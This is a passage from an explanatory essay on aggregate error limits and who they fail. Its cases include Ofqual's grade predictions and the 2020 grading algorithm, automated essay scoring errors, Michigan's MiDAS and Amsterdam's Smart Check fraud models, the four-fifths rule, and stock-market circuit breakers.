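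The two rows for 2015 differ because the later count left out a Northern Irish board. If nothing else changed between the counts, 27 of that board's 33 awards were outside tolerance, and this one small board accounted for most of the awards outside tolerance that year. The four boards that dominate English schools kept to their predictions about 95% of the time.

In 2015 Ofqual accepted every request to go outside the tolerance, and most were for higher grades than predicted. Ofqual may be too lenient, or boards may ask only when they have a strong case, and the counts don't show which. In 15 of the 19 cases in 2019, Ofqual classed the board's evidence as showing that its students differed from those in earlier years in a way that made the prediction less reliable. The procedure is meant for such cases, but this is also the easiest reason for a board to give.

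Checking each award separately can miss a small shift across many awards. If every board finished 0.9 percentage points above its prediction in every large A level subject, no board would have to explain its results, yet a shift of that size across the 814,335 A level results issued in 2025 would mean about 7,300 extra As. Ofqual therefore also looks for what it calls "weakly evidenced systematic trends" across subjects. Counting the awards that finish above prediction could detect such a trend. If departures from prediction were independent and equally likely in either direction, at least 24 of 30 awards would finish above prediction by chance about once in 1,400 years.

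### Do predictions lock in past results?

Suppose better teaching adds five marks to the score of each of the board's 12,000 students. Their GCSE results are unchanged, so the prediction is still 28.0%. The board raises the boundary by five marks, and no one gets a better grade. Mary Bousted, who led a teachers' union, complained in 2015 that schools were "cursed by the yoke of comparative outcomes" because they could not all improve together.

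Benton (2016), in *Comparable Outcomes*, replied that the predictions are not binding. He pointed out that about one in six GCSE awards fell outside tolerance in 2015 and that the share of GCSE English entries getting at least a C rose from 61.7% to 65.4%. Neither figure is strong evidence, because a later count of four boards put the share outside tolerance at about one in ten, and the English results may have risen because different students entered. Benton's stronger argument is that disadvantaged pupils can still catch up with others when overall results are stable.

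The best defence of predictions is that exam boards cannot tell from the marks whether students have improved. A paper that was five marks easier would have produced the same scores as the better teaching did. If a board assumed every year that higher marks meant better students, it would inflate grades and mislead an employer comparing a 2016 grade with a 2026 grade. Ofqual needs a test that stays the same each year to tell whether students have improved or the paper has become easier.

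Ofqual has had the National Reference Test since 2017. Every spring a sample of 15- and 16-year-olds sits it in English or maths, and the results do not count towards their grades. Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) reports that over 13,500 students took the test that year. In maths, an estimated 23.9% performed at grade 7 or above, compared with 19.9% in 2017, and the confidence intervals for the two estimates do not overlap.

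Ofqual did not attribute the whole rise to better maths. Results usually dip when an exam is new and recover as teachers get used to it, and 2017 was the first year of the current GCSEs. Since 2019 the rise has been only 1.3 points. Ofqual still told boards to set the maths boundaries at grades 5 to 9 lower than they would otherwise have been, because the improvement had lasted and neither the choice of schools nor the students' motivation explained it. Ofqual's *The 2026 National Reference Test* (2026) describes the effect as a small increase in the number of students getting higher grades.

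This shows that real improvement can raise grades, but slowly. The maths result at grade 7 was already significantly above its 2017 level in 2019, 2024 and 2025, and Ofqual made no adjustment in those years. Ofqual had required an adjustment in 2020, according to its *NRT annual statement 2022* (2022), although there were no exams that summer.

Ofqual has been slower to act on falling results. The share of students at grade 4 or above in English fell from 69.9% in 2017 to 66.1% in 2026. The fall is statistically significant and almost as large as the rise in maths, but Ofqual saw no clear and sustained trend and did not adjust the grades. *Chief Regulator’s report* (Bauckham, 2025) had recorded a significant fall at the same grade a year earlier, and the 2022 figure was lower still, at 65.3%. Students also reported making less effort on the test, which explains part of the decline but not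 most of it. Ofqual promises to treat rises and falls alike, and another low result in 2027 would make inaction hard to defend.

Bousted's complaint is still reasonable for subjects such as history and physics, which have no reference test. Higher grade boundaries could hide a national improvement in these subjects, and no one could prove it. Ofqual's *Letter to schools and colleges October 2024* (2024) told schools to expect national results broadly similar to the previous year's, and results have stayed similar since. FE News' *Results Day 2026* (2026) reports that the share of all GCSE entries across England, Wales and Northern Ireland at grade 7 or its equivalent rose from 21.9% to 22% in 2026. The Department for Education's *Number of T Level pupils hits record high* (2026) reports that 28.3% of A level grades in England were A or above, up 0.2 percentage points.

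### The summer without exams

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades as similar as possible to previous years. Teachers sent in the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject from strongest to weakest.

Ofqual then used a statistical model to work out how many of each grade a school should get in each subject. Leaving aside some later adjustments, the predicted share of students at a given grade was

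$$P = C + r\,(q - p)$$

Here *C* is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. The term *q* is the share that national patterns would predict for the 2020 students from their earlier results, and *p* is the same prediction for the school's past students. The term *r* is the proportion of the 2020 students whose earlier results were available.

Suppose 20% of a school's past chemistry students got an A or above, where their GCSE results would have predicted 26%. The 2020 group's GCSE results predict 34%. If all 25 students in the group have earlier results, the model gives 20 + (34 − 26) = 28%, or seven students, so the seven whom the teacher ranked highest get at least an A. If only half of them have earlier results, the adjustment is halved and the figure falls to 24%, or six students. The seventh student then gets a B, although her own work is the same.

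Students at the bottom of the ranking could fare even worse. If the formula gave the class a 4% failure rate, one student in 25 had to fail, even if the teacher had expected everyone to pass.

In a normal year, the board predicts how thousands of students will do, but each student's grade depends on her own marks. In 2020 there were no marks, so the prediction determined how many students in each class could get each grade. Under the normal rules, Ofqual sets no tolerance for a board with 500 or fewer matched students because the prediction is too unreliable. The 2020 model relied fully on predictions even for groups of just over 15 students. In a class of 20 where 28% are expected to get an A, the standard error is 10 percentage points, or two students.

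Ofqual knew that small classes were a problem. It measured class size from the 2020 entry and the school's past entries in the subject. Students in classes of five or fewer got their teachers' grades. For classes of between five and 15, the model blended the teachers' grades with its own result, and above 15 it used only the teachers' ranking. This made statistical sense, but teachers' grades were more generous than past exam results, so students in small classes gained an advantage. The share of top grades rose more at private schools, which have more small classes, than at state schools.

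When the results came out on 13 August, the model had lowered about 39% of the A level grades that teachers in England had submitted, or roughly 280,000 grades. Most of these fell by one grade, but about 3.5% of all submitted grades fell by two or more. Just under 28% of the final grades were A or above, compared with about 38% of those teachers had proposed and about 25% the year before. At the national level, the results mostly met Williamson's request.

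An exam board can award the right number of A grades even if many individual grades are wrong, as long as the mistakes balance. Suppose that 3,360 of the 12,000 entrants in the earlier example deserve an A. If the board gives an A to 600 students who do not deserve one and denies it to 600 who do, it still awards 3,360, exactly as predicted, although one entrant in ten is on the wrong side of the A boundary.

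Nobody can say how many grades were wrong in 2020, because the exams never took place. Ofqual had tested its grading model on 2019 results. Teachers had not ranked the students that year, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks, an advantage the model would not have in practice. Even so, the model gave a large minority of students a different grade from the one they had earned.

Ordinary exams also produce wrong grades. In research published in 2018, Ofqual estimated that a student's chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would have given was about 96% in maths but little more than 50% in some English qualifications. Students can normally ask for a review of their scripts, but in 2020 they had no scripts to review and could not appeal against their teachers' rankings.

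Students protested outside the Department for Education, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual withdrew the model. Every student received the teacher's grade, or the calculated grade if it was higher. About 38% of A level grades were then A or above. The change removed the harm to students whom the model had marked down, but it made the 2020 grades hard to compare with earlier ones and favoured students with optimistic teachers.

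Williamson and Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, apologised. Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned the following week, and the government announced the next day that the department's most senior civil servant would also leave. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", though the model had worked much as it was designed to. Williamson, who had set the aim of matching earlier years' grades, kept his job for another year.

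### Essays marked by machine

Some American testing programmes use software to mark essays. Developers train it on essays that people have scored, then compare its scores with human scores on new essays. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) set out acceptance limits that became conventional in the field. Its three authors worked at Educational Testing Service, which runs several large exams.

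The first limit is on agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here *O_ij* is the number of essays that got score *i* from the person and *j* from the machine, and *E_ij* is the number expected if the two sets of scores were unrelated. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The minimum acceptable value is 0.70, at which the machine's scores account for roughly half the variation in the human scores.

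Second, the machine's agreement with a person may be at most 0.10 lower than the agreement between two people. If two people's agreement is 0.82 and the machine's agreement with one of them is 0.71, the machine passes the first test but fails this one. Third, the machine's average score may differ from the human average by at most 0.15 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the limit is 0.18 points.

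Disagreement between human markers weakens the first two limits, because the same software looks worse when compared with a careless marker than with a careful one. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems in the presence of label noise*, tested an alternative that estimates how well the machine predicts an essay's "true" score, the average that a very large number of markers would give. They found it much steadier than kappa when the quality of the human marking varied. Educational Testing Service now includes it in its evaluation software alongside the older measures. It avoids rating software lower because the human markers were careless, but it is still an average over many essays.

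General-purpose language models can fail even the older limits. In *Examining the responsible use of zero-shot AI approaches to scoring essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024), GPT-4o scored more than 13,000 student essays without being trained on scored examples. On a scale of one to six, it scored essays about 0.9 points lower than humans did on average, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American students. A gap of 0.9 points would meet the limit of 0.15 standard deviations only if the standard deviation were at least six points, which is impossible on that scale. Newer models may do better, and training on scored essays should help, but a testing agency would have to verify both.

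A program can meet all three limits and still make serious mistakes on a few essays. Suppose it marks 10,000 essays out of seven, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and wrongly gives zero to 20 essays that deserve six, so the children who wrote them appear unable to write. The average score falls by 0.012 points, or 0.008 standard deviations, and kappa falls by less than 0.02. A program that had been comfortably within the limits would still meet them.

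In 2025, Massachusetts used AI to score essays in its annual school tests, and people read 10% of them as a check. According to NBC10 Boston, a third-grade teacher in Lowell was reading her students' essays that summer and noticed that some of the preliminary scores made no sense. She told her principal, who told the district. An assistant superintendent then read about 1,000 essays and found one scored zero that should have received six out of seven points.

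The district alerted the state, whose contractor, Cognia, found about 1,400 essays with wrong scores. The state attributed the errors to a temporary technical issue and had corrected the results by August. The errors affected 145 districts, with fewer than ten essays per district on average. A district that looked only at its average score would probably not have noticed them.

If the second readings had been a random sample of all the essays, they should have included about 140 of the wrong scores. Either the fault arose outside the process that the sample covered, or staff compared the two sets of scores in a way that made large discrepancies easy to miss. But the state had given districts time to report problems before the results became final, and without that time the teacher's discovery might have come too late.

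She had an advantage over the quality check because she knew what her students could do. Software could partly make up for lacking that knowledge by comparing each essay score with the student's score on the rest of the test and sending the largest mismatches to a human grader. Some of those students would have had a bad day, but a student who reads well and got a zero on the essay would be near the top of the list.

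## Who is harmed while the totals stay within limits?

When errors fall mostly on one group, a limit on totals can miss far greater harm than the marking fault in Massachusetts caused. Suppose the invented office meets its 3% target exactly, with 3,000 wrong payments on 100,000 claims. People with irregular hours make 10,000 of those claims, and the office gets 2,000 of them wrong, or 20%. The other 90,000 claims contain the remaining 1,000 errors, a rate of about 1.1%, so claimants with irregular hours are 18 times as likely as other claimants to get a wrong payment.

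This group could fare much worse before the director had to act. If its error rate doubled to 40%, the office would make 5,000 errors in all, or exactly 5%, which is still within the band.

The auditors could detect the higher error rate among people with irregular hours by sorting their existing results by type of claimant. Their sample of 1,000 claims includes about 100 from this group, and about 20 of those will be wrong, compared with three at a 3% error rate. A high error rate is harder to detect in a smaller group. If a group makes up 1% of claims, the sample contains about ten of its claims, and even at the ordinary 3% rate, about one sample in 29 would have two or more errors among those ten by chance.

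### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had committed benefit fraud and what penalty they owed. The trade magazine Government Technology reports that it ran without human backup until 7 August 2015 and went through cases dating back to 2007. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in that time. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

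The 93% is the share of fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of all claims that the agency got wrong. If the agency had handled a million claims in those two years, the 20,965 false findings would be about 2% of them, which would have met a 3% error target. If the agency had measured its success by the amount of fraud it detected, it would have counted every false finding as a success.

Many of the errors came from averaging quarterly wages. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported on a second set of cases, in which the computer had flagged claims as fraudulent but staff had been involved to some degree. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had originally used this method. For example, a woman might earn $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose her job, and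 claim benefits for the other seven. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter, which averages to $500 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a similar calculation.

Few of the people affected appealed in time. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people whom MiDAS accused, so they could not file timely appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The agency eventually reviewed more than 62,000 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that it reversed about 44,000 of them and refunded $20.8 million. Most of the unappealed findings were wrong, so the low number of appeals was not a sign of accuracy.

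The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. It confirmed the change in a federal lawsuit settlement, which it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefit. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). A parent who had made a small mistake could have to repay a whole year's benefit. Families went into debt, and some fell into poverty.

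The lower house of the Dutch parliament set up a committee that questioned witnesses under oath. The committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"; Tweede Kamer, 2020), and the government resigned the following month.

Officials reportedly assumed that 80% of the parents in a suspect group were guilty. Even if that had been true, stopping the benefits of 1,000 such parents would have punished 200 innocent ones. The assumption also makes weak evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a missing receipt is twice as common among fraudsters as among honest parents. When a receipt is missing, an official who starts from 80% will be about 89% sure of fraud, while one who starts from 3% will be about 6% sure.

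### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019 and wanted to avoid these mistakes. A caseworker normally screens each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit homes unannounced. More than half of those investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped that screening with Smart Check would lead to fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified.

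The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and sent every application scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, but knew that other characteristics could stand in for them.

They therefore measured how the model treated different groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the original model:

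| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but against Dutch applicants on the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation harms the person investigated and the city wanted to spread that harm evenly.

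### Why the measures conflict

The table implies that the records labelled about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating. When these base rates differ, the measures generally cannot all be equal. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *t* the share of problem cases that the model catches, and *d* the share of its flags that are wrong. The share of blameless people that it flags is then

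$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{d}{1-d} \times t$$

If two groups have the same *d* and *t* but different values of *p*, this share must differ between them, unless the model makes no false accusations or catches nobody.

For example, suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, with 100 problem cases in A and 200 in B. In each group, the model catches 60% of the problem cases, and half of its flags are wrong. In group A it catches 60 people and wrongly flags 60 of the 900 blameless ones, or 6.7%. In group B it catches 120 and wrongly flags 120 of 800, or 15%. A blameless person in group B is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. The city could give group B a stricter threshold, but then flags would no longer be equally reliable in both groups, and the model would probably catch a smaller share of the problem cases in B.

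A more accurate model can narrow the gaps in wrongful flags on several measures at once, and a perfect one would close them. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it claims that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. Under the formula, an imperfect model cannot achieve equality on every measure at once, so the city still has to decide which inequality matters most.

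The base rates are uncertain because caseworkers supplied the labels. If they were too quick to find fault with migrants, part of the gap between 47% and 60% reflects their prejudice. A model that is equally accurate for both groups when measured against those labels can still reproduce the prejudice.

### What happened when Smart Check went live

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers this way, which few agencies do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and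 Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave problem cases less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more weight if the applicant had a Western one, and did the reverse for blameless cases. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, got wider.

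The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, saying it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It also called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

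The arithmetic supports the council on this point. Of 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. Even a model that caught 80% of the frauds and wrongly flagged only 10% of the rest would flag 24 fraudsters and 97 honest people. The city could answer that Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud, and that caseworkers faced the same problem.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that correcting the bias against migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of Dutch men, 20% of Dutch women, 20% of migrant men and 10% of migrant women. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 15% for men, women, Dutch people and migrants, even though Dutch women and migrant men are wrongly flagged twice as often as the other two groups. Checking every combination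 of traits soon leaves too little data in each group. Sex, nationality, parenthood and three age bands make 24 groups, so 1,600 applications would average about 67 per group.

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

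Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with, so the scores were too high for ordinary applicants. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. That gap is about 1.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least as large, in either direction, about once in 13 pilots.

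Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, but he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

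Stopping was reasonable even on uncertain evidence, because applicants could face investigation. The city at least had some evidence about whether its model was biased. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

### Limits for each group

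Agencies can also set a limit for each group instead of one for the total. The best-known example is the four-fifths rule from American employment law. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) explains that if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, the difference generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 60 of 100 male applicants and 45 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the limit. The employer would have had to hire at least 48 women to reach 80%.

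The rule triggers further scrutiny of a hiring test rather than setting a quota. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination, an employer whose test has a disparate impact can defend it as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The challenger can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective test with less disparate impact.

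A ratio based on favourable outcomes can miss severe harm when most people get a favourable outcome. In the example that opens this section, the office paid 80% of claimants with irregular hours correctly, compared with 98.9% of everyone else. The ratio is 81%, so the office would pass a four-fifths test even though one group has an error rate 18 times as high as the other's. Comparing the error rates would reveal the problem. The four-fifths test is also unreliable for small numbers. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 60%, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 80%.

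The federal government is abandoning this approach. In 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to move away from disparate-impact liability, which holds an organisation liable for unequal effects it may not have intended. That December, the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. In June 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which concluded that the employment guidelines were unconstitutional. Under its reading, unequal effects matter only as evidence that an employer probably discriminated on purpose, and ordinary tests and background checks are presumed to be related to the job.

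Other agencies followed. The Labor Department rescinded its version of the guidelines, effective 26 October 2026. On 16 October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the main parts of its version. On 28 October, the EEOC also voted to rescind its guidance on criminal records in hiring, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* (2026).

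The Office of Legal Counsel argues that a limit on unequal effects pushes employers to make decisions based on race to stay within it. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009 because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. Former leaders of the enforcement agencies reply that the Court has repeatedly treated the bans on unequal treatment and unequal effects as compatible. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they also criticise the opinion for relying heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

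The incentive is real and resembles the one that food-aid error rates create. But looking for intent works poorly with software, because a model trained on old cases can badly harm one group without anyone having wanted it to. Investigators who look for a motive may then find nothing.

Despite these changes, private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, and some states are moving in the opposite direction. New Jersey's rules on disparate impact cover automated hiring tools, and Illinois bans the use of AI with a discriminatory effect in employment. The most lasting effect may come from a separate EEOC proposal to stop requiring employers to keep data that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. Without such data, an employer or regulator could check only the totals.

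### Is the human process any better?

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that an automated system should be compared with the human process it would replace, which also makes mistakes. When Amsterdam stopped using Smart Check, for example, welfare applications went back to caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found those caseworkers biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that going back to them was also a decision, even though it didn't look like one. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

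Adding people to an automated process does not necessarily make it accurate either. By May 2017, the agency had overturned 6,872 of 14,454 fraud findings (47.5%) in the Michigan cases with some staff involvement. That is much lower than 93%, though the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and nearly half of the accusations were still false.

Error rates are enough to choose between software and staff only when both decide the same cases, make the same kinds of mistake and offer the same chance of correction. If the software then makes fewer mistakes overall and no group does worse, it is hard to see a reason to prefer the staff.

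Suppose the office's staff and a new program both get 3% of payments wrong, and the same 100,000 people claim every month for a year. Either way, the office makes 36,000 errors. If the staff's mistakes are independent, about 30,600 people get at least one wrong payment, but only about 490 get three or more. If the program always fails on the same kind of claim, the same 3,000 people get a wrong payment every month. Most households can get through one month with a wrong payment, but after twelve they may lose their homes.

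One advantage of correlated errors is that a single correction can remove them all. Michigan could search for every case in which it had averaged wages, whereas an office with a hundred careless clerks would have to check file by file. Human errors can also be correlated, for example when officials share a prejudice or have been told to assume guilt. So how much automated errors differ from human ones depends on how quickly someone notices the pattern.

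The faster a system makes decisions, the more people it can harm before anyone notices a mistake. In the cases that Michigan first reviewed, MiDAS had made about 950 false findings a month for 22 months. Software can also examine people whom no clerk would have had time to investigate, including those with claims from years before. A program that is wrong half as often as a clerk but investigates ten times as many people will make five times as many false accusations. An agency therefore needs to compare the number of people harmed as well as the error rate.

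It also needs to count the errors that remain after appeals. If staff get 5,000 claims wrong and appeals correct 80% of them, 1,000 people are left with a wrong decision. If software gets only 3,000 wrong but appeals correct 20%, because the letters are late or nobody can explain the score, 2,400 people are left with one. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in Amsterdam, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". With prompt notices and a working telephone line, the same software could easily leave fewer people with wrong decisions than the staff would.

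Comparing software with staff also assumes that the task itself is worth doing. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's city council, discussed with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. Because they have not applied, these people are not counted in the error rate of either the caseworkers or the model.

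## When a limit is crossed, should a rule or a person act?

When wrong payments at the invented office go above 5%, the director has to report to the minister while payments continue. The office could instead program its computer to stop paying at 5%, or give each branch a few weeks to fix the problem before the director hears about it. It could also have a clerk check doubtful claims before paying them. An automatic stop is fast and predictable, but people who expect it may act early. A clerk can notice what the program has missed, but only with enough time, information and freedom to disagree.

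### Trading halts in the United States

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6%. The exchanges responded with circuit breakers, rules that stop all share trading for a set time after a steep fall. The idea is that a pause gives traders time to find out what has happened before they decide whether to sell. Today the trigger is a fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, from the previous day's close:

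| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

A shared data system checks the index every second and alerts the exchanges when the index crosses a threshold. No official has to approve the trading halt. The 7% and 13% triggers can each halt trading only once a day.

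The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) traces how the exchanges arrived at these numbers. They first set the triggers as fixed numbers of points. In 1988 the first trigger, 250 points on the Dow, was a fall of 12%. Share prices then rose so much that by 27 October 1997 even a raised trigger of 350 points was a fall of only 4.54%. The Dow reached it that afternoon, and trading stopped for half an hour. Less than half an hour after trading resumed, the index hit a second trigger at 550 points, and the market closed for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, later noted that the Dow had fallen by 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and found little evidence that the market had been running short of buyers.

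When the invented office reset its baseline every year, its trigger moved away from the error rate and never took effect. The exchanges had the opposite problem: their trigger stayed fixed while the market grew. In 1998 they switched to percentages and set the first trigger at 10%. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell by about 9% within minutes and rebounded almost as fast, without a halt. The exchanges then lowered the first trigger to 7%. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey quotes MIT finance professor Hui Chen as saying that regulators relied largely on "intuition and trial and error".

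The present triggers had their first real test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days:

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market. All 9,000-plus securities stopped trading promptly, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices also swung less once trading resumed, but the report is inconsistent about how much less. In its analysis, the swings in most shares settled at the level of the surrounding turbulent weeks, while in its conclusion they returned to about January's level. The group consisted of the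 exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, with advisers from large trading firms, so its members were largely judging their own rules.

Nobody knows how those days would have gone without a halt. Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices approached the trigger, and thought the market would probably have been fine.

Even this automatic system depended partly on people. The futures exchange in Chicago did not receive the automatic alert, so its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays. BNN Bloomberg's *Stock tumult dredges up memories of COVID trading halts in U.S* (2025) reports that the American market had not halted again by 4 April 2025, when the S&P 500 fell by as much as 5.97%.

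### China's four-day rule

China introduced its own circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. According to China Daily (2016), trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of large companies moved by 5% in either direction, and the market closed for the day at 7%. The index hit both triggers on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January. That day, the fall took only one minute after the pause to grow from 5% to 7%, DW reports, and trading lasted 13 minutes in all, according to Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016). The regulator suspended the rule that evening. By then, share prices in Shanghai had fallen 12% since the end of December, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016).

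The regulator's spokesman denied that the rule was the main cause of the slump, but said it had done more harm than good. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the triggers were too low and too close together. American officials had found the same two faults after the 1997 halts.

A rough calculation shows how much the spacing matters, even if nobody panics. Suppose that after the first halt the index moves at random, with no tendency to rise or fall, and that its standard deviation over the rest of the day is *σ* points. The chance that it falls at least another *b* points before the close is

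$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. In China *b* was two points. In the United States, where the first halt comes at 7% and the market closes at 20%, it is 13.

| From first halt to closure | *σ* = 2 points | *σ* = 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points (China) | 32% | 62% |
| 13 points (United States) | Almost zero | 0.1% |

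On a turbulent day, a Chinese trader who saw the first halt had good reason to expect the market to close. Anyone who needed to sell had to do so as soon as trading resumed, and those sales made a closure even more likely.

### The magnet effect

As the price nears the trigger, it moves faster because traders hurry to get out before the halt. Market specialists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a model that compares the same market with and without a halt. Investors can't sell their shares during a halt, whatever the news, so they are less willing to hold shares when a halt looks near. Sellers must then accept a lower price to attract buyers, which brings the halt nearer.

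To test the model, Chen and his coauthors examined trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the index got closer to a trigger, prices became more volatile, large falls became more likely relative to large rises, and people traded more. Volatility also rose faster and faster over the last stretch before the trigger, as the model predicts. This acceleration is better evidence than the general pattern, which would prove little alone because falling markets tend to be volatile with or without a trigger.

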